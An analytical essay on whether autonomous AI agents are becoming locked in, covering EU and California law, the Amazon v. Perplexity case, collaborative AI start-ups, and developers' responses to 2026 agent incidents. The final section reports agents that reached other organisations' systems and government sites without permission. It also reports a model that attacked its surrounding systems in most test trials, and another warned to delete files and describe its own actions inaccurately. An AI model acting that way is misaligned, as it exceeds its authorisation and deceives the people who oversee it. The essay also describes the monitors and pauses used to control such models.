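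The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU therefore changed a binding law in about eight months, six days before the original deadline.

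The first postponement lasts 16 months, the same amount of time the foundation in the earlier example had to start work. Companies can use that time to build agents into hiring or lending before anyone can enforce Article 14 against them. But suppliers know the new date, and those who want to keep their European customers have a reason to include the oversight controls now.

California's rule on dismissals takes effect sooner, on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, the employer may not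 use the system's output. The employee must also get written notice.

The meaning of "primarily" is unclear, and The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that the courts will have to decide it. The civil penalty of $500 per violation may also be too small to change much. Suppose corroborating a dismissal takes $120 of a manager's time. Complying is cheaper for an employer who expects to be caught every time, but if the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected penalty is only $50, which is less than the cost of complying. Lawsuits can also bring punitive damages and legal fees, which makes the real risk larger but harder to estimate.

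SB 947 covers systems that "assist or replace" a person's judgement, so it treats software that gives a manager a score much like software that decides for her. It isn't mainly about agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the typical system as predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations. Under the law, an employer could still let an agent run the payroll or draft the dismissal letter.

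Other California laws signed at the same time come closer to regulating whether professionals use AI as an agent or as a tool. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that one bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that another stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs. A lawyer who uploads a file and signs whatever comes back would presumably break that rule, but one who reads and corrects the agent's draft might not, depending on how courts interpret "fully". Such rules guarantee some demand for products that keep professionals involved, though not necessarily for products that let them direct the work.

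From January 2027, California employers who announce a mass layoff caused wholly or substantially by AI or other automation must name the job functions and the type of technology involved, and the state will publish summaries, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A funder could use these summaries to see where agents are replacing people. The summaries won't cover companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off, which was much more common in Anthropic's interviews.

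### Who is visiting the website?

A shopping agent is of little use if shops can legally block it. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop. A federal judge temporarily barred the agent in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

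The federal law against hacking prohibits access without permission, so much depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) explains that the judges decided the user, not Perplexity, had access, because Comet's agent needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon. Contract law had reached a similar position in 1999 by treating the program as its user's tool. Extending this reasoning could also make users responsible when their agents break a website's rules.

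Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Both rulings concern only the temporary ban. The lawsuit continues in San Francisco, and Amazon could still win.

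*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The decision is preliminary and concerns computer-access laws, so it doesn't settle whether a shop may block agents by technical means or enforce its terms of use. It also relies on the user's direction, so an agent that reorders office supplies for a year on one instruction would be a harder case.

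If Amazon eventually wins against Perplexity, agents could become more expensive than tools. Perplexity claims that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. Someone who uses an augmentation tool to compare kettles still looks at the page herself, so a shop has less reason to exclude the tool or charge for access. If Perplexity wins, agents will face one less obstacle, and tools will lose at most this advantage.

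MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also wrote that a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Protecting agents from such a ban could help them become established. But the judges probably didn't think agents were established already, since they called the technology nascent, so the ruling is poor evidence that it is too late to change course.

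### How a rule can discourage agents and then entrench them

Regulation reduces lock-in by raising the cost of starting to use agents, but it also increases lock-in because companies that have already paid that cost have less reason to stop using them.

Suppose a bank can assess a loan application for $4 with an agent or $10 with a tool that helps an employee decide. A new rule then requires human oversight. For the agent, the bank needs a monitoring system that costs $2 million and lasts four years, plus $3 of an overseer's time per application. With the tool, oversight adds only $1 per application, because an employee already makes each decision.

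| Cost per application | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $4 | $10 |
| After it, at 50,000 applications a year | $17 | $11 |
| After it, at 500,000 applications a year | $8 | $11 |
| After it, once the bank has paid for the monitoring system | $7 | $11 |

Before the rule, every bank would prefer the agent. After it, a bank with fewer than 125,000 applications a year should choose the tool, while larger banks should keep the agent. But a small bank that has already bought the monitoring system compares $7 for the agent with $11 for the tool, and stays with the agent until the system needs replacing. The $2 million is a sunk cost unless the bank can sell the system or also use it to check its employees' decisions. A funder who wants small banks to consider tools should therefore reach them before they buy the system.

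The same rule could have a different effect if courts accepted a quick signature as oversight. The overseer's time might then cost 20 cents instead of $3, and the rule would mostly make using agents respectable. If the law required an employee to decide each case, the agent would lose most of its advantage. A funder can't predict which will happen just from knowing that a government is regulating agents, and needs to look at what the law requires the person to do.

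Companies can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty, so it is unlikely to push them towards tools. It may even make agents easier to sell, because suppliers can reassure cautious customers by following it. But a voluntary framework can become harder to ignore. A public buyer could require compliance in its contracts, or a court could treat a recognised framework as the level of care expected of a competent company.

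### Coding the texts

To compare texts as different as a Chinese plan and a California statute, a researcher could code each one in three ways:

- **Binding or not.** A text is binding on a company if someone outside the company can penalise it for a breach.
- **Agents or a person.** A text presupposes agents if it would lose its purpose in a world without them. It requires a person if a system that ran with nobody in charge would break it. Some texts do both. The researcher should also record whether the person must direct the work, check it or merely be able to stop it.
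- **Cost of amendment.** This records who has to agree to a change and how long the last one took. Nobody publishes a price, so time is the best available substitute.

| Text | Binding on companies? | Agents or a person? | Cost of amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus guidelines | No, they direct officials | Presuppose agents, alongside smart devices | Low for the State Council, but rising as ministries build on them |
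| Singapore's framework | No | Both; people must be accountable | Low; revised after four months |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Presupposes agents | Low until products depend on its standards |
| US "electronic agent" provisions | Yes | Presuppose agents, including simple programs | High; nearly every state would have to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires a person who can override and stop | Fairly high; the last change took eight months |
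| California's SB 947 | Yes, from July 2027 | Requires a person who checks | Moderate; passed a year after a veto |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | On the temporary ban only | Allows agents that a user directs | Low while the case continues |

The amendment times come from Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for Singapore, which revised its text on 20 May, and from the legislative record for the two statutes. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a predecessor to California's law in October 2025 as "overly broad". The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. Its supporters gave up most of that scope to get a law, so California's time of one year understates what passing the law required.

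Among the texts that assume the use of agents, only the old contract provisions bind companies. The two statutes that require human involvement also bind companies, but neither requirement has taken effect. None of the seven texts requires a person to direct the work. On this evidence, the law has not locked in agents, but it does little to protect augmentation tools.

A funder would learn very little from counting the laws and standards that define agents. Governments write rules about agents when agents are popular, whether or not a better tool could still displace them, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, as it is for data-centre spending.

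A much stronger sign would be a binding rule that only an agent could meet. For example, a financial regulator might require banks to answer every suspicious-transaction alert within ten seconds, around the clock. No employee could do that with a tool, so the law would have to change before a bank could go back to having employees use AI tools for this work. No rule in the table requires anything like this. A second postponement of Article 14 would be weaker evidence, because the high-risk duties apply to augmentation tools as well as agents.

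| Test | Number of official texts about agents | Binding rules that only an agent could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | Yes, though many also require a person | Yes |
| Cost of reversal? | Low for guidance, higher for statutes | High, since both the law and companies' systems would have to change |
| Leads or lags? | Lags, since officials respond to products | Leads, if the law passes months or years before it applies |
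| Separates open from closed? | Hardly at all | Well, for the work the rule covers |
| Does the source gain? | Little from the texts, but industry helps to write standards | Little, since anyone can read the law |

Two people could independently code 50 texts for about $40,000, at four hours each per text and $100 an hour. Changing the texts would cost more, but a small funder could still afford to try to change guidance and standards. American private foundations face heavy taxes on money they spend lobbying legislators, but taking part in standards bodies generally doesn't count as lobbying. An engineer and a lawyer could join NIST's meetings for perhaps $500,000 a year, or 1% of a $50 million budget. They could argue for a standard way for users to take back any step of an agent's work, which would make it easier for one product to serve as both an agent and an augmentation tool.

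Researchers could also use California's new law to test what a duty to involve a person does in practice. Before July 2027, they could record how a group of California employers and a similar group in other states use AI in dismissals, then check again a year later. The law would have changed who directs the work if the California managers were reviewing the evidence themselves and sometimes reaching a different decision, but it would have added only a formal approval step if they were approving nearly every recommendation in a minute or two.

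## New entrants with a different design: Thinking Machines Lab and Humans&

The law does little to protect augmentation tools, so they will have to win customers from agents on their own merits. Two well-funded start-ups are trying to build products that could do this. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company has developed a model that listens and responds while its user is still talking. Former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google launched Humans& later that year to make software that helps people work with each other.

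Such companies provide fairly direct evidence of whether the dominant way of working with AI can still be changed. If a start-up raises money, trains a capable model and wins users who stay, a collaborative design can still enter the market with that much funding. If one capable team after another fails at the same step, that step may be what is making change harder. Teams that can't raise money face a different problem from teams with a good product that nobody adopts.

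### A conversation in 200-millisecond pieces

Most AI systems take turns with their users. The model waits while the user types or speaks, then replies, and takes in nothing new until it finishes or the user interrupts. Voice assistants usually rely on a separate, much simpler program to detect when the user has stopped talking. That program may treat a pause for thought as the end of the user's turn.

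Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, from May 2026, presents a model that works without turns. TML-Interaction-Small repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and generates 200 milliseconds of output. This cycle continues through silences and while both sides are speaking, so the model also learns from pauses and interruptions. It can translate while someone talks, or speak up when it detects a mistake on the screen.

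The company trained the whole system from scratch, including the light input layers that convert speech and images into a form the main network can use. Many other models depend on large, separately trained components for this. The company's model has 276 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 12 billion at a time. The Decoder points out that earlier, smaller models such as Moshi also process listening and speaking together, though their developers concentrated on speed.

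Two hundred milliseconds is too short for difficult reasoning, so when a request needs more thought or a web search, the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a background model. The background model returns results as it gets them, while the interaction model keeps talking to the user and brings in each result at a suitable moment.

A lawyer could use such a system to rehearse an argument aloud, with her draft on the screen. She asks it to interrupt if she gets a date wrong, and to look for recent cases on late delivery. It interrupts her to correct a date. A minute later it tells her that an appeal court has just rejected an argument like her second one, so she drops that argument. If she had given the whole brief to an agent, she might have learned about the case only from the finished document, if at all.

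### Quick to reply, weaker at reasoning

The company compared its model with real-time models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some of those models answer at once, and others reason first.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival that answers at once | Best rival that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying, in seconds (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
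| Spoken tasks that need software tools, % (FD-bench v3) | 68.0, with the background model | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| Spoken conversations that test reasoning and instruction-following, % (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 |
| Spoken reasoning questions, % (BigBench Audio) | 75.7, or 96.5 with the background model | 81.4 | 96.6 |
| Questions about a video, % (QIVD) | 54.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| Following written instructions, % (IFEval) | 89.7 | 89.6 | 95.2 |

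The model's largest lead is on FD-bench v1.5, which plays recorded speech to a model and scores how it behaves when, for example, the user interrupts, murmurs "mm-hm" or turns to talk to someone else. Three of the four quick rivals beat it on questions about video. It also trails the best reasoning modes on several tests, although the background model nearly closes the gap on spoken reasoning questions.

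Thinking Machines Lab ran or chose all of these tests, though some of its rivals' scores come from outside evaluators. It also created two tests and adapted three others. In one, the model has to count repetitions of an exercise on video. The company reports that existing models stay silent or give wrong answers on the adapted tests. This is plausible because those models wait for someone to speak, but a developer usually does well on tests it designed around its own new feature.

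None of the tests measure whether people do better work with the model. A funder would learn more from a trial with real users, like CollabLLM's, than from another test of response time.

Fast, natural conversation also doesn't guarantee that the user directs the work. AI Central's *Quality Has Been Solved* describes Griffin, a video model that Tavus released in October 2026. It sees, hears and speaks at the same time, in 320-millisecond pieces. On a conversation test scored by Nvidia, it got 3.83 out of 5, against a human reference score of 3.92. In Tavus's own study, 26 of 54 people believed after a one-minute call that they had spoken to a real person. A law firm could use a model like this to help its lawyers rehearse, or to replace its receptionist.

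### Software built for taking turns

Thinking Machines Lab also had trouble with serving software, the programs that run a trained model for its users. Existing software handled frequent small inputs badly because each input required significant extra work. If that work took a hypothetical 50 milliseconds, someone who sent one question and read a long answer would not notice it, but an hour of conversation split into 18,000 pieces would accumulate 15 minutes of delay.

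The company solved this by keeping each conversation open in the chip's memory and adding each new piece to it, so the server no longer has to set up the conversation again each time. It contributed a version of this method to SGLang, an open-source project.

The original problem is a small example of path dependence. Most developers had built turn-taking models, so the shared software suited those, and a company with another design had to do extra engineering before it could compete. But the next company can start from the SGLang version, so C(t), the cost of changing the paradigm, can fall when an entrant publishes what it had to build. A small funder could help by paying engineers to publish and maintain fixes like this.

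Ordinary chatbots take turns too, so this is evidence about turn-taking more than about agents.

Speed may be a more lasting disadvantage. Thinking Machines Lab says its larger models are still too slow for live conversation. An agent can spend a minute on each step while its user does something else, but a collaborator that pauses that long is hard to work with. Each new generation of large models may therefore be useful in agents before it is fast enough for real-time collaboration. The company quotes another developer's documentation for a recent model, which reports that some people found it too slow for interactive work and that long autonomous runs made better use of its coding ability. Faster chips and smaller models should narrow the gap, but until they do, agents will have an advantage in any comparison based on raw ability.

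### A hybrid, followed by models for agents

The background model is an agent that plans, uses software tools and works without supervision. Thinking Machines Lab calls this kind of ability essential. The system is therefore a hybrid that could operate at several of Feng and colleagues' levels. If the lawyer asks for a complete brief and chats with the interaction model while waiting for it, the interaction model is only a more pleasant way to give orders to an agent.

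In Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), Murati says she wants AI systems that are "more like a tandem bike" than systems that advance on their own. But only the front rider steers a tandem, and this design could put either the person or the AI in front.

The company's later releases lean towards agents. In July it published Inkling, a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company's mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment", and also describes the model's skill at agentic coding. Inkling can process audio, but its November successor, Inkling 2 Small, can't. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company trained the newer model on hundreds of thousands of long coding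 tasks and acknowledged that it wasn't fully optimised for conversation.

A smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, also came out in November and can run on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. According to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*, the company warns that the model, when used as an agent, may delete files without asking and describe its own actions inaccurately. The company recommends requiring a person's confirmation before any step that may be irreversible.

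Thinking Machines Lab promised a wider release of the interaction model before the end of 2026, but this doesn't seem to have happened by early December. The company may be moving towards agents because developers will pay for them. Or it may be building a stronger background model, which would need coding and planning skills but not audio. The next interaction model should help show which explanation is right. If the company spends another year improving only its agent models, the first will look much more likely.

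The Inkling models could still help people who want to build augmentation tools. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that the first Inkling was the strongest open-weights model from an American lab at its release, though it trailed the best Chinese ones. A funder could use Inkling to test a set of collaborative training tasks. Thinking Machines also offers Tinker, a service for adapting models to particular tasks, and could earn money from it whether customers trained models for augmentation tools or for agents.

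### Humans& and its rivals in group chat

Humans& raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.48 billion. It was three months old and had about 20 employees, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Conheça startup de IA que vale US$ 4,5 bi*. The investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google Ventures.

Andi Peng, a co-founder of Humans&, previously worked at Anthropic, which she says was training its model to work autonomously. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His* quotes her as saying, "I think of machines and humans as complementary," but expresses skepticism that the company and its backers are as benevolent as they sound. Her co-founder Eric Zelikman thinks asking AI questions and getting answers won't help people do more together.

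Thinking Machines Lab's model works mainly with one person, while Humans& wants to improve how people work with each other. One of its first projects was an AI messaging app, according to *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, February 2026). In a law firm, such an app might detect that two lawyers were relying on different versions of a witness statement and ask them which was right, leaving the decision to them. But it could also choose a version itself and tell them afterwards, so its design would need checking too.

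Humans& already had a competitor when it released its product, Boba, on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026) reports that Wabi opened its shared assistant to the public on 19 October. Groups can use Wabi's assistant for free to plan trips or make their own calendars and trackers. It is too early to tell whether groups will keep using either product.

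Reaching users can cost much less than Humans& has raised. Shapes' *AI Enters the Group Chat* (2026) announced $8 million in funding for an app in which friends talk to AI characters together. The company says the app had more than 400,000 monthly users at the end of March, six times as many as in January. But most of them are between 13 and 30 and use it to socialise, and the characters can start conversations unprompted. The app's growth shows that a small company can still find an audience for a new kind of AI product, but it offers little evidence about tools for work.

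Renbarger includes Humans& in a wave of start-ups building AI with human characteristics. Another is Aaru, which was valued at almost $1 billion in December 2025 and wants to replace market research with agents that simulate customers. The total raised by "human-centred" AI companies would therefore include both businesses that help people work and those that do the work in their place.

### What investors are betting on

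Investors can back a company that they expect to fail. An investor who thought Humans& had a 10% chance of becoming worth $45 billion, and would otherwise be worth nothing, could reasonably value it at about $4.5 billion. Felicis argues that AI needs "new models and new ways for people to interact with them". That may be sincere, but Felicis owns part of Humans&, and its argument provides no evidence that anyone is using the product.

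Investors may also make money even if the design doesn't succeed, because large developers will pay heavily for the people who created it. Observer reports that Murati rejected a $1 billion offer for Thinking Machines Lab in mid-2025, and that Meta has since hired five of the company's founding members. According to Contrary Research, three of the company's six co-founders had left by January 2026, one for Meta and two for OpenAI. Researchers are a redeployable asset, in the sense used earlier, because someone who can train an interaction model can also train an agent. Money spent on hiring them therefore doesn't commit anyone to collaboration for long.

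Some investors also sell to the companies they fund. Nvidia has invested in both start-ups and will sell chips whichever way people use AI. In March it made what the two companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, which will install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest hardware from 2027. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* reports that Nvidia's chief executive has said a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50–60 billion. That is at least 25 times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in mid-2025, at a valuation of $12 billion.

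Contrary Research described Thinking Machines Lab as having no revenue in early 2026, although the company had discussed raising more money at a valuation of $50 billion. Neither start-up seems to have published revenue figures since. Their fundraising shows that a famous team could raise hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a collaborative design in 2025 and early 2026, but there is no evidence yet from either company that customers will pay for one.

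Their success would also be weak evidence about what a funder with $5 million could achieve. Humans& raised $480 million in one round, and Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion. A small funder couldn't start a similar company, but it could pay for research that such a company might use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers $100,000 each, plus $25,000 in credits for Tinker. Its suggested topics included independent tests of real-time interaction and ways for people to steer an agent during a long task. Five million dollars would pay for 40 grants of that size, including the value of the credits.

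### Observations that would change the estimate

A funder should decide now what would count as success, because both companies will be able to find some encouraging number to publish. Downloads and sign-ups would be poor measures, since people often try a free app only once. A better target might be that, by the end of 2027, a million people use one of these companies' collaborative products for work every week, and at least half of new users are still active after six months. An outside researcher should also sample sessions, with users' permission, and check how often people make decisions that change the course of the work.

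Thinking Machines Lab could fail by never releasing its interaction model widely, or by selling it as a voice interface for agents that work alone. Humans& could fail by losing its users to Wabi, or a larger company might buy it for its staff and close the product.

Success would be much more informative than failure, because most start-ups fail anyway. Suppose the target has a 30% chance of being met if the window is open for companies of this size and a 5% chance if it is closed. Meeting the target would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, so a funder that had put the chance of a closed window at 50% should lower it to about 14%. Missing the target would have a ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so the same funder should raise its estimate only to 58%.

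The reason a company fails could matter more than the failure itself. If Thinking Machines Lab lost its remaining founders and ran out of money, that might reflect disputes inside the company. If it released a product that helped people do better work, but law firms still refused to buy it because their systems accept only finished briefs, that would be strong evidence of lock-in. Interviews with former customers could help distinguish these cases.

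| Test | Money raised by collaborative start-ups | Users who keep working with a collaborative product |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | Partly, since the same companies also build agents | Yes, if someone checks who directs the work |
| Cost of reversal? | Gives a rough price for entering the market | Shows what one company spent to win its users |
| Leads or lags? | Leads, often by a year or more | Lags behind funding, but can lead a wider change |
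| Separates open from closed? | Weakly | Well if the product succeeds, poorly if it fails |
| Does the source gain? | Yes, founders and investors want to attract more money | Yes, unless an outsider verifies the figures |

A large developer might also copy the design. If OpenAI or Google put a good interaction model into a product that hundreds of millions of people already use, Thinking Machines Lab could go out of business while its way of working spread. A funder that cares about the direction of AI should count that as a success, provided users still directed the work.

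## How developers and customers responded to the agent incidents of 2026

We may not know until the end of 2027 whether Thinking Machines Lab and Humans& have won lasting users. The agent incidents of 2026 offer a quicker test. In mid-2026, agents that AI developers were testing reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists three such cases involving the company's own models, plus one from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Meta had reported similar behaviour. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

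If people can still move away from agents, a scare as large as the 2026 incidents should lead some of them to do so, or persuade developers to sell more products that keep people in charge. If it is too late to change, developers are likely to fix their security and carry on selling the same products.

### What a shock can reveal

This reasoning works only if the shock affects the people who choose the products. The models in Anthropic's cases were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented its July incident (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A law firm whose agent drafts briefs could reasonably conclude that its risk had barely changed. Suppose the agent saves the firm $100 a brief and a breach would cost $1 million. The firm should give up the agent only if the news raises its estimate of the chance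 of a breach by more than one in 10,000 per brief. A firm that keeps its agent may be free to give it up but see no reason to.

New designs also take time to develop. Thinking Machines Lab presented its interaction model about 15 months after its founding. A large developer that changed course in August 2026 and worked at the same speed would not have a new design to present until about November 2027.

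A lack of movement in the first six months is therefore weak evidence that the window is closed. The probability that no large developer moves its main products towards human direction in that time might be 0.95 if the window is closed and 0.85 if it is open. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a funder who had put the chance of a closed window at 50% should raise it only to 53%. If a large developer did make such a move, the ratio would be 0.05/0.15, and the funder should lower the estimate to 25%.

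### From August to December

OpenAI acted first. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the July incident and the early evidence about Astra, so the incident alone may not explain the pause. Work on customer-facing products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

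Anthropic at first took the opposite position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By the end of the month it had disclosed a temporary pause of its own (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026), which affected its reinforcement learning (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security (ITPro, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*).

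On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "progress will still seem fast". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Eight days later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

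The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. It now trains its most capable models without internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will continue until the company considers its safeguards adequate.

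On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

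Anthropic went further on 30 November. It delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. A few hours after this announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

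Developers kept releasing new products throughout this period. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

| Date | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | Delay, added safeguards |
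| August | Anthropic pauses some training and moves 150 engineers to security | Delay, added safeguards |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces limits on Astra's cyber features and a monitor that stops suspicious actions | Restricted access, added safeguards |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training, then resumes it without internet access | Delay, added safeguards |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay |
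| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Added safeguards, all voluntary |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining and holds back new frontier models | Delay, restricted access |

None of these responses is a change towards systems that people direct.

### Slowing down without turning

The delays were small compared with the increase in the speed of development. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, so it did not stop completely.

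Outsiders can't check how long the delay was. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date and can decide when to resume. The company had already told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month". Tech Trenches is sceptical but accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that reassigning 100 staff was also a real sacrifice.

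Companies may gain from announcing such delays. In September, Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

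Critics who found the proposals too weak mostly asked for stricter limits on capability. Representative Greg Casar, for instance, wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Both sides were arguing about how powerful AI should become and how quickly, and under either proposal a law firm could still hand whole briefs to an agent.

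The new safeguards may make agents harder to displace. OpenAI built a test from the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of trials without its commercial safeguards, and Astra never did. If Astra behaves as well outside OpenAI's own tests, customers have one less reason to give up agents. Developers have also paid for monitoring and isolation systems that would be much less useful if augmentation tools replaced agents. Training without the internet could add to this spending, because OpenAI may need more simulated websites.

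### The nearest things to a change of direction

One of Astra's safeguards does leave some decisions to the user. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the product may ask the user to review the action before it continues. Tasks sent through the API stop instead. OpenAI warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

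This makes unattended work slightly more expensive. If the monitor wrongly stopped 2% of briefs, and each stop cost a lawyer who had left the agent running overnight $500 of working time, the average cost would be $10 a brief. A lawyer who was watching could approve the action and continue within seconds. But she would be an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, and only for that action. OpenAI also plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and hopes its future models will never trigger the monitor.

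Amodei's November proposals include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, so that "humans stay in the loop of AI development". He suggests developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this purpose. The rule would protect the role of AI researchers, but not that of lawyers or accountants who use the finished product.

Training is a more promising place to look for signs of change. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour. It could replace the ones it removes with environments that reward a model for leaving decisions to its user. But it doesn't need to do this to prevent unauthorised actions, since an agent can respect every restriction and still do the whole job alone.

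Humans&'s Boba and California's new workplace law both came after the incidents, but work on both had started before them, so they are weak evidence of a reaction.

### What customers did

American banks are the best example of customers reacting. Hindustan Times linked their tighter controls on agents to the July incident. These controls are safeguards, but some banks' backup plans for running without an agent could also make it easier to stop using agents. A bank that has practised assessing loans without its agent knows which staff and documents it would need if it stopped using the agent for any reason.

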